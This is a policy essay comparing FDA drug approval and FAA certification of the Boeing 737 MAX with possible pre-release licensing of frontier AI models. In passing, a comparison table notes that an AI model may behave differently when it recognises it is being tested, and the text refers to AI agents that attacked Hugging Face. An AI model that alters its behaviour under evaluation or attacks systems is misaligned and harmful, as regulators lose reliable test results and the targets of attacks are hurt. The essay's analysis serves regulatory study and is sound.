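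The study doesn't cover safety either. Peltzman addressed that in a longer work. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), it estimated the net cost of sickness and death that the withheld drugs could have prevented at $300–400 million a year. FDA officials attacked his findings at Senate hearings. The fall in new drugs is well supported, but the claim that the law did more harm than good depends much more on his assumptions.

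### What faster review saved

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that patients lost at most about 56,000 years of life to drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the benefit.

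Philipson and Sun later valued the gain at $18–31 billion and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6–16.6 billion. The lowest estimate of the gain is only slightly above the highest estimate of the cost. Critics argue that the calculation understates the harm from withdrawn drugs, citing Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew after researchers linked it to heart attacks. A count of withdrawals also leaves out harm from drugs that stay on the market with new warnings.

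Even so, these studies make a good case for paying for more reviewers, because an application that sits unread delays treatment without producing any evidence. The gain from faster approval can be very large in an emergency. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" for health and the wider economy.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

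The fees came with deadlines, which may have made approvals less safe. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found more safety problems in drugs that the FDA had approved just before a deadline than in drugs it had approved at other times. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures but maintained that the conclusion still held. Of 88 drugs that the agency approved near its deadlines between 1993 and 2005, 15% later had severe safety problems, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. That is only about 13 drugs, so a few errors in classifying them could matter a lot.

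Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved in that window had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that reviewers had cut short their final discussions, when they normally work out warnings and risk management plans. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained errors. After correcting the data, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety.

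Cohen and colleagues instead looked at dates on which no law required a decision. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64% of their approvals in December, whereas an even spread would give 8.3%. Drugs approved in December, at the end of a month or just before a major holiday also had more reported side effects, including deaths. These drugs were no more complicated than others, and companies had not timed their applications to arrive for the rush. The economists estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They couldn't measure how many patients benefited from getting the drugs sooner, and reports of side effects are an imperfect measure of safety.

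There is strong evidence that reviewers hurry to meet deadlines, but the evidence that their haste harms patients is suggestive and disputed. An AI regulator could reduce the danger of rushed reviews by having an option besides final approval or refusal at the deadline. Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which the regulator rechecks some drugs from busy periods before giving final permission. If the regulator had not finished testing Tern after 30 days, it could let Tern's developer serve a few hundred customers for another 30 days while it finished, provided that such a small trial would keep the risk low.

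### Which mistakes people notice

Regulators have a reason to be too cautious because critics can name the victims of a bad approval but not those of a delay. A patient harmed by Vioxx has a medical record and may have a lawyer. Nobody can identify a patient who died in 1968 because a company never developed a drug, so Peltzman had to estimate the number of missing drugs with a statistical model.

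Deadlines and approval counts, by contrast, push regulators to approve faster. Anyone can see that an agency has missed a deadline or approved few drugs this year, while the side effects of a hasty approval may take years to appear. A regulator's caution probably depends a good deal on which of its mistakes the public notices.

With AI, the harm from approving a dangerous model and the harm from delaying a useful one may both be hard to see. A hospital hit by ransomware may never learn which model helped to write the attack, and another hospital can't know which flaws it would have fixed with a model that officials held back. A regulator could publish how many models were waiting, how long each had waited and which approved models had later caused incidents. That would make it harder for officials to look good by counting only one kind of mistake.

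### Approval first and proof later

For some serious diseases, the FDA approves a drug on early signs that it works, such as a shrinking tumour. As a condition of this accelerated approval, the company must run further trials to confirm that patients benefit, for example by living longer.

Ian Liu and colleagues tracked 46 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. After more than five years, follow-up trials had shown a clinical benefit for only 43%, but the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024). Companies had withdrawn 22%, and 15% still had no final outcome after a median of 6.3 years, according to HealthDay's *AACR*. The FDA therefore converted about 29 approvals when only about 20 had shown a benefit, so at least 9 of the conversions lacked that proof.

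Some patients may have gained years of treatment that they would have missed under a slower system. But a company that can sell a drug before finishing its follow-up trial has little commercial reason to hurry, especially if it fears the result. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that Congress has since made it easier for the FDA to withdraw these approvals when companies don't keep their commitments.

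A requirement to gather follow-up evidence needs a date on which permission ends if that evidence hasn't arrived. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while the UK AI Security Institute was still running follow-up experiments, and it did not announce that continued sales would depend on them. A regulator could give Tern permission for 90 days, after which its developer would have to switch it off unless outside testers had finished their work and found the risk acceptable.

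### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines can't fly a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, certifies it. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Boeing paid and managed the employees who did this for its aircraft.

On 8 March 2017, the FAA certified the first 737 MAX as the twelfth variant of an existing aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Certification of a variant concentrates on what has changed since the earlier version. One change was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of this before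 they approved the aircraft.

Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights that crashed. The Lion Air crash in October 2018 killed 189 people, and the Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 killed 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

Boeing had evidence of the danger years earlier. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency.

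The FAA also let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, although its own analysis suggested that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS. It expected Boeing to finish a repair in time. It grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare two sensors and to give pilots more control, and the FAA required simulator training. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more say over which of their employees may act on its behalf. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain decisions about critical systems. Crashes are too rare for anyone to measure the effect of these changes the way economists measured that of drug deadlines.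 A panel blew off a 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 because bolts were missing, but that was a manufacturing fault and provides little evidence about the new certification rules.

Regulators could still delegate much of the testing of AI models, because developers know their own systems best and outside testers are scarce. But after the 737 MAX, they would be unwise to let a developer's employees decide which bad results to pass on. A regulator could require the raw results of every failed safety test and repeat tests of its choosing. It should also hear about changes a developer makes after a review begins, like Boeing's strengthening of MCAS.

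### Would a drug-style regulator suit AI?

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would let companies release frontier models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Trump's order the following month instead ruled out compulsory licences under its testing program.

In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) still calls for compulsory vetting. He says that the United States vets medicines, cars and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that the government's AI testing body, with a budget of $15 million, has too little money for systematic assessments. Cars are a weak example, since American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Medicines are a more useful one, because the drug industry's fees pay for reviewers, which suggests a way to solve the budget problem.

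Another argument for approval is that it produces knowledge. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies needed evidence to enter the market. AI developers already publish many test results, but they mostly choose the tests themselves. Under an approval rule, a regulator could require every developer to run the same tests and withhold approval until it had the results.

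However, an AI model differs from a drug or an aircraft in ways that make its test results less reliable.

| | Drug | Airliner | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after approval | Same active ingredient, though doctors may find new uses | Major design changes need approval | Developers retrain it, and users add tools |
| Main test results | Survival, symptoms and side effects | Performance against engineering standards | Scores on stand-in tasks and behaviour in simulations |
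| Possible response to being tested | None | None | Different behaviour if it recognises the test |
| Copying | Requires a factory | Requires a factory | Requires only the weights and enough computers |
| Withdrawal | Recall unsold stock | Ground the fleet | Switch off a hosted model; no recall for published weights |

Carpenter, who led the studies of FDA deadlines, also wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell. They define approval regulation as a government licence that depends at least partly on required experiments, and argue that a simple version would fit the risks of frontier AI badly.

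*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* objects that drug-style review would be too slow for AI models, which are often replaced by newer ones after only 10–15 months. The FDA's target for an ordinary drug review is 300 days, or about 10 months, which could be a model's whole commercial life. Even the 180-day target for urgent drugs would take up 40–60% of it. Reviews of AI models would have to finish within weeks, which makes hurried decisions more likely.

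The same essay argues that a model has unlimited uses, while a drug treats a specific disease. This is partly right, although doctors often prescribe drugs for uses the FDA hasn't approved. A regulator can approve a drug for one kind of cancer and judge the later trials against that purpose. With Tern, the regulator would have to choose which of thousands of possible uses to test. The AI Now Institute (2024) therefore thinks that FDA methods suit particular applications, such as a medical chatbot, better than the general model. But a gate that covered only applications would have missed the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

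People may also turn to riskier alternatives while they wait. *Peltzman Revisited* reports that before the FDA approves a drug, patients make heavy use of potentially unsafe treatments outside its control. An AI user who can't get Tern may similarly download an open-weight model with no safeguards. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, says the danger of political retaliation is particularly high for a product that can generate speech.

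The FDA already faces some of these problems because it regulates medical devices that use generative AI. DHInsights reports that in 2026 the agency asked the public what to do when developers can't fully specify future changes to a device during testing. It also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. That would be much the same trade-off as accelerated approval for cancer drugs, and it would need a firm date on which permission would end if monitoring had not resolved the uncertainty.
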